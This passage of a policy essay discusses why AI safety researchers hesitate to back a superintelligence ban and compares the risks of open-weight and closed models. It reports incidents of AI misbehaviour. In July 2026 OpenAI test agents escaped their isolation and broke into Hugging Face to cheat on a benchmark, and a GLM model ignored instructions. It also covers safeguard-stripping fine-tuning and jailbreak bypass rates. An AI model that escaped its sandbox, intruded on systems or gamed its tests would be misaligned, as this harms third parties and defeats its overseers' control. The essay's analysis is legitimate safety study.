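They also point out that asking for a rule that binds every company is more loyal to an employer than asking it to accept restrictions alone. Buteau recounts that friends at AI companies accepted this argument but still expected their colleagues to react badly. This expectation is believable, because a colleague who hears "this should be illegal" may not notice that the law would apply to competitors too.

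### Losing influence inside a company

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest reply. He thinks a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company whose cooperation he needs. He worries that senior figures would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening when they recommended safer training methods. He isn't worried about dismissal, because it would create a martyr.

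Nanda also doubts that a ban is politically achievable or that governments would implement it well, and he doesn't think alignment is hopeless without one. So he isn't really hiding support for a ban because he lacks courage. He asked critics to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis", and disagreement probably explains much of the silence.

AI companies control what their staff say. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who called the company's review process an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff looking for unflattering implications in papers and blog posts. Nanda thought a researcher who criticised the whole AI race on a podcast would probably lose permission to give interviews. Soares replied that a company that did this would be "alignmentwashing", using its safety researchers to make a reckless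 project look responsible, and that the researcher should then consider leaving and saying why.

Nanda answered that large companies are not that coherent. The staff who approve interviews are paid to avoid bad publicity, so their caution is little evidence of whether the engineers who train models will accept advice. He suggested circulating a memo inside the company instead. Soares agreed that for a researcher with no public profile this was probably even better than speaking publicly, although it does not inform voters or legislators.

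People can also be more afraid to speak out than the real danger warrants. A former OpenAI employee recalled being scared to speak even when they did not much care whether they kept their job. The Anthropic employee regularly criticised the race at work and did not find that this harmed them, but expected other companies to be less tolerant.

By September 2026, several current employees of AI companies had endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

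These endorsements show that current staff can support a ban under their own names, but not that they can do so without risk, because the people with most to lose were the least likely to sign. Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees publicly asked governments to shut down every company, including their own, and that prediction still looks reasonable. Far more signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, but they were asking for much less.

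### Wording, and the fear of a permanent ban

Bagiński and Buteau also circulated a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence, mostly among safety researchers outside the leading companies. Some agreed with it but wouldn't sign. The pair went through these researchers' reasons in a second post in 2025.

Many objected to the statement's wording because they found a term ambiguous, wanted their own concern included, or would have put the point differently. Bagiński and Buteau answer that nearly everyone prefers their own version, and that a statement with every qualification would attract few signatures and readers. Signers can publish their reservations separately. Bagiński and Buteau accept that someone who thinks the statement misrepresents their view has a good reason not to sign.

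A commenter thought the people who wrote a sentence and then looked for signatures should have first asked the most important researchers what they would be willing to sign, and based the sentence on their answers. Another reader said the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had worked this way. But a statement written to win broad agreement can leave its demand unclear. Buteau says a policymaker pointed out that the 2023 statement could be read as a request for more research funding, since it never mentioned stopping anything.

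A researcher who refuses to sign a statement because of one word may be avoiding a real misunderstanding, since small differences in wording matter. An OpenAI researcher replied to the first post that racing to superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Some readers took this as support for stopping now, but Nanda thought that even an opponent of any government ban could agree with it. Another OpenAI employee opposed a ban on AI in general but would "happily support" one on dangerous superintelligence.

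Other researchers feared endorsing a ban that would never end. Bagiński and Buteau reply that any law can be repealed, and that they want a ban about as hard to overturn as the restrictions on human cloning or nuclear proliferation. They admit that such a ban could outlast its usefulness. Their reply works for a statement that doesn't mention permanence, but less well for the Sanders–Casar bill, which does. A researcher who wants a ban to end when alignment is solved has reason to ask for an amendment before endorsing that bill, but could still easily express public support for a ban that ends on that condition.

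### Political capital

Asking for something unpopular can use up political capital, meaning goodwill and credibility. A safety group that looks extreme for demanding a ban might lose the meetings it needs to win a smaller law. For example, BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres in March 2026, some Democrats called it "China First" and "idiocy".

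Voters were less hostile to restrictions than those Democrats were. In November 2026, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). People vote against data centres for many reasons, including electricity prices and noise, so these were not votes against superintelligence. But the results suggest that politicians can misjudge how unpopular a restriction on AI would be.

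Survey results are similar, though as usual they depend on the question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That is close to the institute's own proposal for a prohibition, but the figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who might be satisfied by good safety tests. The 97% in BeInCrypto's headline, which Sanders cited, is the share who want AI safety to be subject to rules, and someone can want rules while opposing every ban.

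The midterm elections tested whether candidates pay a price for favouring regulation. Super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent heavily on both sides. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, had started with more than $100 million. By mid-October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter. These are some of the results:

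| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Spending by industry-aligned AI super PACs | $27.9 million |
| Spending by safety and populist AI super PACs | $44.4 million |
| Candidates opposed by Tomorrow Together, which favours AI regulation | all 6 lost |
| Candidates opposed by Guardrails Alliance, another populist group | all 5 lost |
| Leading the Future's only competitive general-election race, in South Carolina | lost |

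The first four rows come from Gage, and the last from Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Public First, a group that supports regulation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Public First had an obvious interest in saying so. Democrats won almost everywhere that night, so a group opposing Republicans in close races would have done well whatever it thought about AI. Groups favouring restrictions also spent about 60% more than the industry's groups. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026)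 notes that more people said the same of other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The poll also doesn't show what those voters wanted done about AI.

The elections are therefore decent evidence that a candidate can support AI regulation without being punished for it, but much weaker evidence about a ban. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the winning Democrats don't agree on a policy either. Still, anyone who says in late 2026 that voicing concern about AI ruins a politician's career needs newer evidence than the veto of SB 1047.

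British legislators have been bolder. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government said this was not the right approach, but each signatory can now point to 70 colleagues who hold the same view.

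### Waiting for a visible disaster

Some researchers would rather wait to support a ban until one could succeed. One researcher signed the 2023 pause letter but later thought it premature. This researcher expected that within a few years there would be clearer evidence of misalignment, and AI systems that could help more with safety research during a pause. If people call for a pause too early, others may ignore a later call made at a better time.

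The best reply is that people can say an agreement to stop would be better than this race without predicting that disaster is close, so they won't be embarrassed if nothing happens. Buteau still uses the 2023 extinction statement in conversations with officials, and argues that experts can make this kind of judgement without knowing the right date for a pause. Researchers who wait for a disaster before explaining their views may also be too late, because legislators will then choose from policies that have already been proposed.

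Events have since weakened the case for waiting. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that by August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported models going rogue, and researchers had used AI to develop new viruses. In September, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued against waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Those who said in 2025 that they would speak after a warning should at least say whether these incidents count. If the incidents don't count, it would help to say what would, because the next accident may be one that people can't recover from.

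The same events also give some support to those who prefer to wait. Axios describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, and he did so only after the incidents of that summer. Accidents and better models probably moved opinion more than any open letter.

### Modest laws as preparation

A ban needs inspectors, legal definitions, records of who owns the chips, and officials who understand training runs. A law that only requires reports can start to put these in place. Someone who wants a ban might therefore work full-time on a reporting law because they see it as the quickest honest route to something stronger.

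California offers some support for this. After the veto of SB 1047, the state passed the narrower SB 53. In September 2026, Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Hashim expects Congress to go further in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. An agency with the power to refuse approval would already have much of the staff and authority a ban requires.

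But legislators may pass a modest law and go no further. Companies that have adapted to it may say the problem has been dealt with, and its supporters may find it awkward to admit they never thought it was enough. Weak demands can also be hard to organise around. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does "can only rally so many people".

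A campaigner can avoid much of this problem by describing a reporting law as a first step and saying what the second should be. That might lose the law a few votes, and SB 1047's drafters would probably say that a few votes were what they lacked.

### Signing only if others sign

Several of these reasons depend on what other people do. A lone employee who calls for a ban looks like a crank or a troublemaker, but one of five hundred making the same call doesn't. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Everyone would rather act together than not at all, but nobody wants to act alone. Bagiński and Buteau use the traditional example of the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the others to chase rabbits will do the same, even if all of them would prefer the stag.

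Nobody here gains by defecting once the others cooperate, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, so good information about the others can be enough to solve the problem. The Anthropic employee would probably have quit if many people at other companies had felt the same way and been ready to act on it, but the employee didn't believe that they were.

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers with these attitudes to a statement supporting a ban:

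| Researchers | Willing to appear on |
|---|---|
| 5 | a list of any length |
| 15 | a list of at least 20 names |
| 40 | a list of at least 50 names |
| 40 | no list |

In a group of 100 researchers, 60 might support a ban. If they sign an ordinary open letter one at a time, the first five sign and then everyone else waits. An outsider would conclude that only 5% of the group supports a ban.

A conditional pledge gets around this. The organisers fix the wording, set a minimum of 50 names and a deadline, and collect signatures in confidence. If they reach the minimum in time, they publish all the names at once; otherwise they delete the list without publishing any. All 60 supporters can sign safely, because none of them can end up on a published list of fewer than 50 names. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use the same rule, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

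The organisers have to set the minimum about right. If they set it at 20, the 40 more cautious researchers stay away and the list has 20 names. If they set it at 70, the pledge fails even though 60 people support it. To avoid guessing, they could ask each signer for their own minimum and publish the longest list that meets the minimum of everyone on it, which here has 60 names. Bagiński and Buteau offered something like this when they invited nervous researchers to sign on condition that a certain number of their peers did.

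A pledge may not need many people. Soares thought that even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The organisers must be trustworthy, though, since a leaked list would expose the people who had asked for protection. A pledge also can't make people support a ban. It would help the Anthropic employee but not Nanda, who stays quiet mainly because he thinks other policies are better.

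### Compromise and deception

A policy adviser who wants a ban but campaigns for a reporting law is compromising, as is normal in politics. The adviser becomes deceptive by telling a legislator that the reporting law would be enough, or by calling a ban naive while privately hoping for one. Most people in this debate do something in between, saying true things that leave a false impression.

Nanda has said that he makes only true statements in interviews and avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He thinks audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back. He conceded that some listeners will still draw the wrong conclusion, which he considers a real drawback, but one worth accepting. Soares thinks the drawback is too serious when companies use alignment research to justify continuing to develop AI. He argues that listeners who hear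 a cheerful scientist discussing technical progress reasonably infer that the scientist thinks the race is acceptable.

Soares seems right that researchers who prefer a stop and speak publicly about safety should say that they prefer one. He isn't asking for much, since a sentence at the end of an interview would be enough. His argument is weaker for researchers who never speak in public, because their silence misleads far fewer people, and it doesn't apply to those who oppose a ban.

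Bagiński and Buteau go further and want the safety community to be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of people who join AI companies without speaking out. One commenter called this a threat, and another predicted that people would soon feel pressure to make statements more extreme than their beliefs. Buteau denied threatening anyone and said that nobody is owed respect. But the main reason for collecting signatures was to show what experts think, and they are weaker evidence of that if researchers sign to keep their friends.

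Buteau also reports that some politicians, after hearing that many experts fear extinction, ask whether those experts support stopping. A researcher who has come to promote a testing bill but also supports stopping can say so, then explain why the bill is still worth passing. If the researcher changed the subject, the politician would be left believing that the experts only want the tests.

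## How open and closed release differ in risk

Some people who would not ban advanced AI would still stop developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Others think publishing them makes the world safer because it keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. The dispute is about what developers do with models they have already built, a choice that greatly affects some dangers and barely affects others.

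### What changes when a developer publishes weights

The developer of a closed model controls access to it and can therefore watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards that fail, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers permanently lose these options when they publish a model's weights.

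Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars. Well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it to their own needs, according to research cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Licence terms don't help much either. The same report mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military work that their licence prohibited.

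In return, outsiders get a model they can run privately, adapt to their tasks, and keep using even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. When the US government put Anthropic's models on an export-control list in 2026, the company had to disable access for a while. Nobody could have switched off a model customers had already downloaded. Some safety research, including part of the AI Security Institute's work, also requires the weights.

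Most people will use a published frontier model through a company that runs it for them, because the model is too large for a laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes, and holding it in memory requires at least 18 H100 chips. A criminal could rent that many. Smaller models are easier to run. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), has 320 billion parameters, so three H100s could hold it in the same format.

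### Which dangers depend on publication

The table compares publishing a highly capable model with keeping the same model closed.

| Threat | Effect of publishing weights | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | raises it | one attacker may be enough, and defence is slow |
| Cyberattack | raises it at first; unclear in the long run | attackers and defenders both gain |
| Misalignment | little effect on whether a dangerous system exists; makes it harder to withdraw | the danger starts during training and testing |
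| Weight theft | removes it for that model | nobody needs to steal a public file |
| State repression | little effect for major powers; may raise it elsewhere | major powers can train their own models in secret |
| Concentration of power | lowers it | more people can use and adapt the model |

The last row gives the main reason people cite for supporting open models. Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) that someone with full access to a powerful model has far more power than someone limited to a restricted service. If AI became powerful enough, only those rich enough to train a model or ruthless enough to steal one would have full access. Brooks warns in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they can't inspect or control.

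Howard argues that misuse can be countered because most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use powerful models to protect each other. This defense works best where many people can each fix part of the problem, as programmers do when they repair software. It works less well against an engineered virus, because millions of well-meaning people with good models would still need a vaccine, factories to make it, and time to distribute it.

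Publishing a model removes the risk of theft only because anyone can then obtain it, including would-be thieves. This does not help people who fear that a foreign government will steal the model, but it may do a good deal to help those who fear that only thieves and large companies will have it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. A model can help a terrorist without adding much risk, just as paper and electric light can. The marginal risk depends on how much easier the model makes an attack and whether it helps defenders as much as attackers.

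Suppose a closed model becomes able to carry out serious cyberattacks in January, and an open model can do the same in June. If the closed model's safeguards have kept criminals from using this skill, the open release gives it to them for the first time, even though the skill is already five months old.

Let *H* be the number of extra attacks a month if criminals had unrestricted access to the skill, and *a* the share of those attacks that the closed model's safeguards already fail to prevent. If another developer will publish an equally capable model after *m* months anyway, the June release adds about

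(1 − *a*) × *H* × *m*

attacks, before subtracting any that defenders prevent by using the same model. With 20 attacks a month, safeguards that fail 10% of the time, and a rival release three months later, the total is 54. If an equally capable open model is already available, the release adds almost nothing.

The five-month delay has some value because defenders can use it to prepare. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Defenders still have to repair the flaws they find, and five months may not be enough.

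Marginal risk can mislead when developers compare each release only with the previous best open model. Ten releases that each make attackers 5% more effective will together make them 63% more effective, although every developer can truthfully say its own contribution was small. Two developers can also each justify publishing now by pointing out that the other is about to. A regulator therefore has to compare a new release with a fixed baseline as well as with recent models.

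### A model deliberately tuned for harm

OpenAI ran an unusually thorough test of marginal risk before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as it could. Most earlier developers had measured only how often their models refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to what an attacker could do after modifying the weights.

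The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. This training did little damage to its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on hacking exercises.

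The biology version was still generally weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training for that task. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser. The hacking version was also weaker than o3.

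OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because another open model already scored about as well on most tests. The researchers did not tune those other models for harm, so the tests probably understated their worst-case abilities and slightly overstated the risk added by releasing gpt-oss.

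This was good evidence for publishing gpt-oss in 2025, but it doesn't apply to stronger models. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High capability in biology. An open model of that strength would have failed the first part of the test, whatever other open models could do.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. OpenAI did this to a limited extent for gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained with the extra biology data. Once both models had been trained not to refuse, they scored about the same on biology tests.

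More thorough filtering seems to work better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions meant to measure knowledge relevant to biological weapons, while their general knowledge hardly suffered. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million word fragments of the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

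These were small models, so it isn't certain that the method would work on frontier models, which might work out some of the missing biology for themselves. A capable agent with a search engine could also look it up. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge to find flaws in a program. Filtering out topics also wouldn't remove any tendency a model has to cheat or evade oversight.

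### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models have been catching up with closed ones in cybersecurity. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that the best open models matched closed models released 6 to 10 months earlier. By July 2026, the gap was 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. It was further behind in a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

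Price matters to attackers too. A long attempt at the network task cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which got less far. The institute says its tests probably understate what open models can do, because it didn't try to get the best out of them. But the simulated network had no defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

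CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found a similar gap in overall ability. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Kimi K3 came after GLM-5.2 and was better, but still well behind the frontier. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known browser flaws, it never took over the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

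Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later. The company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, Z.ai shared the model with trusted partners and launched a service that uses it to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

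Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In their simulations, simple methods bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison deserves some caution, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model released so far.

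The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it has recorded for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. If that tendency grows with capability, open models will bring misalignment as well as misuse to the people who download them.

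A gap in months is a poor guide to the difference in ability. Kimi K3's results show that a model five months behind a fast-moving frontier can be unable to do something that the best models do easily. But GLM-5.3 shows how quickly such a difference can disappear.

### The July 2026 escape

The most serious AI accident so far involved a closed developer testing a model before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what happened to an internal research model that the company never intended to release and that ran with fewer safeguards than its public products.

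Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. But the agents found ways to communicate and get online, and some broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. A smaller number of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test and nobody had told them to attack another company, so this was misalignment rather than misuse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the grading program would require more.

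OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related failure in early July did not recognise its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

A ban on open-weight models would not have prevented any of this. The case also weakens Howard's argument that developing a model can't be harmful because models do harm only when people use them. Developers use a model when they test it, and a law that regulates only products on sale would miss that use.

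Open weights did help the victim, Hugging Face. To reconstruct the attack, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

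Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Closed developers could solve much of the problem by approving investigators before an emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. But a small company without this approval may still need an open model when it comes under attack.

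Keeping the model closed let OpenAI lock away the weights once it discovered the problem, which it could not have done with a published model. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and some of the people who run them will have even less oversight than OpenAI did.

### The industry letter after Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington because it performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Some officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected Moonshot had tuned the model to do well on standard tests, but thought its release would undermine most existing ideas about AI policy. Those ideas depend on a government being able to supervise a few companies and the services they run, which becomes much harder once people can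 download powerful models.

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August it had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The companies argued that open models let small businesses, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier.

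The signatories conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They added that closed models can be stolen or can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The July escape and Hugging Face's investigation fit this argument well. The letter's comparison of open weights to open-source software is less convincing. Programmers who find a flaw in open-source software can publish a repaired version, and most users have a reason to install it, but an attacker who has an old model without safeguards has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

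The letter also defended distillation as a widely used technique and argued that targeted legal and commercial rules were the right way to deal with unlawful copying.

### Amodei's two fears and three proposals

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July, it published a reply by Amodei, *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said he agreed with much of the letter.

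Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He says this has little to do with whether models are published, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and police. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may be riskier here, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

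Amodei made three proposals:

- **Chips:** the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- **Distillation:** it should crack down on companies that copy American models' abilities on an industrial scale.
- **Testing:** every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

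The chip and distillation proposals are mainly meant to keep China behind, but they would also slow the release of strong Chinese open models. Amodei says distillation can bring these models to within a few months of the frontier. The testing proposal is meant to address misuse and misalignment. He wants testing to be global, which would require China's cooperation, and he thinks China might agree because a biological attack would threaten it too.

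Amodei disagreed with the signatories' claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against the virus would take years even in the best case. He wants to settle such questions through testing.

The same test can have different consequences for open and closed models. A closed model could pass with its safeguards switched on, since the developer can keep them on. A tester would have to examine an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because anyone could remove them. A powerful model might then be legal to offer as a closed service but illegal to release openly. A strict test could therefore rule out open releases near the frontier, though Amodei is right that this isn't a ban on open models as a category.

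Treating open and closed models differently would be reasonable if the test measured real danger, but a fair test would also consider what happens if someone steals the closed model. Anthropic's safety policy quotes a finding that no company can currently protect its weights from the best state hackers, so a developer should not assume that its model will always run with its safeguards in place.

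### Sanfilippo's objections

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer known as antirez, fears that AI could cause human extinction, but he considers open weights the mildest of its risks. In response to one of Amodei's essays, he argued that the first serious accident would probably happen inside a frontier laboratory, while staff were testing a new model or using one carelessly. He cites the July escape, which is good evidence for this.

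He also thinks leaks are a bigger danger than releases. A frontier model takes up only a few terabytes, so one person with access and bad intentions could copy it. He says developers publish open models only after testing them and after similar models have been available as a service for some time. A leaked model could be far ahead of anything defenders have prepared for.

A leak could be worse than a release, but it might not happen, whereas publication certainly gives everyone the model. A thief may also keep the file secret, which would leave the model out of most criminals' reach. Sanfilippo also gives developers too much credit for testing, since very few of the releases in the analysis that Thorbecke cites came with a safety report. Z.ai's two-week delay is encouraging, but GLM-5.3's safeguards still failed most of the time in Anthropic's simulations.

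For biology, Sanfilippo relies on filtering the training data. He argues that a model trained without certain branches of science would remain useful for other work, and that nobody could fit enough of the missing knowledge into a prompt to make up for it. *Deep Ignorance* supports the first claim. The second depends on how much knowledge an attacker has to supply, and it will become less reassuring as prompts get longer and search tools improve.

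The two dangers he fears most are that a few individuals will use AI to create a catastrophic virus and that AI will escape its developers' control. Publishing models could make such a virus more likely, so his claim that open models are a mild risk holds only if developers filter them well or the models stay too weak to help create one.

He thinks restrictions can create the imbalance in cybersecurity that they are meant to prevent. Volunteers who maintain important free software may not get into a company's access programme, while attackers with money can use a frontier model or train an open one for hacking. The Hugging Face investigation is a good example of this problem.

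Sanfilippo also rejects Amodei's view of China. He points to America's recent wars and unstable politics, and doubts that China would be more likely than America to impose military domination on the world. He also says that, as far as he knows, no country with an early technological lead has ever tried to make its advantage permanent. European empires seem to be a counterexample, since some used better ships and weapons to rule other peoples for centuries. But his argument that Americans are not obviously safer owners of superintelligence doesn't depend on this claim.

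He wants common rules for what happens inside laboratories and an international safety organisation that governments recognise, because a company should not decide alone whether its model is safe. Amodei also wants outside testing, so the two men are closer on this than on open models.

### The accusation of commercial motive

Google and OpenAI, which also sell closed models, did not sign the letter at first. They signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics including David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

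The technology adviser Eric Miller argues in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, that only rich companies can afford independent tests and compliance with complicated rules, and that suppressing open models would force customers to buy access from companies like Anthropic. He cites Amodei's warning to the Senate that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path".

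Amodei's proposals would help his company in some ways. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation would make it harder for rivals to learn from Claude. Miller's complaint about small companies is weaker, because Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. A ten-person company is unlikely to train a frontier model, but it might well build its product on one that a strict test would keep off the market.

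The best evidence against the accusation is that Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, even though he admitted that a ban would protect companies like his from competition. Someone who cared only about Anthropic's sales would have found it easier to support the ban or say nothing.

The companies that signed the letter have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) asks whether their support is genuine. It reports that on 23 July Brockman avoided directly opposing a ban but said that "having more models is a good thing". By 17 August he was warning about open models with hacking skills near the frontier, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. He may have been responding to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced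 three days earlier, or to a new competitor. Both sides had money at stake, so their motives do little to settle who is right.

### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used the models for customer service, programming and inventory.

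The committees' chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, modify it, rename it and build it into other products without telling anyone where it came from.

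They also fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese developers, who are selling at a loss with state support. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Open weights limit this danger, since China can't take back a model that a company has already downloaded. But a company that wants the next version may have to accept worse terms.

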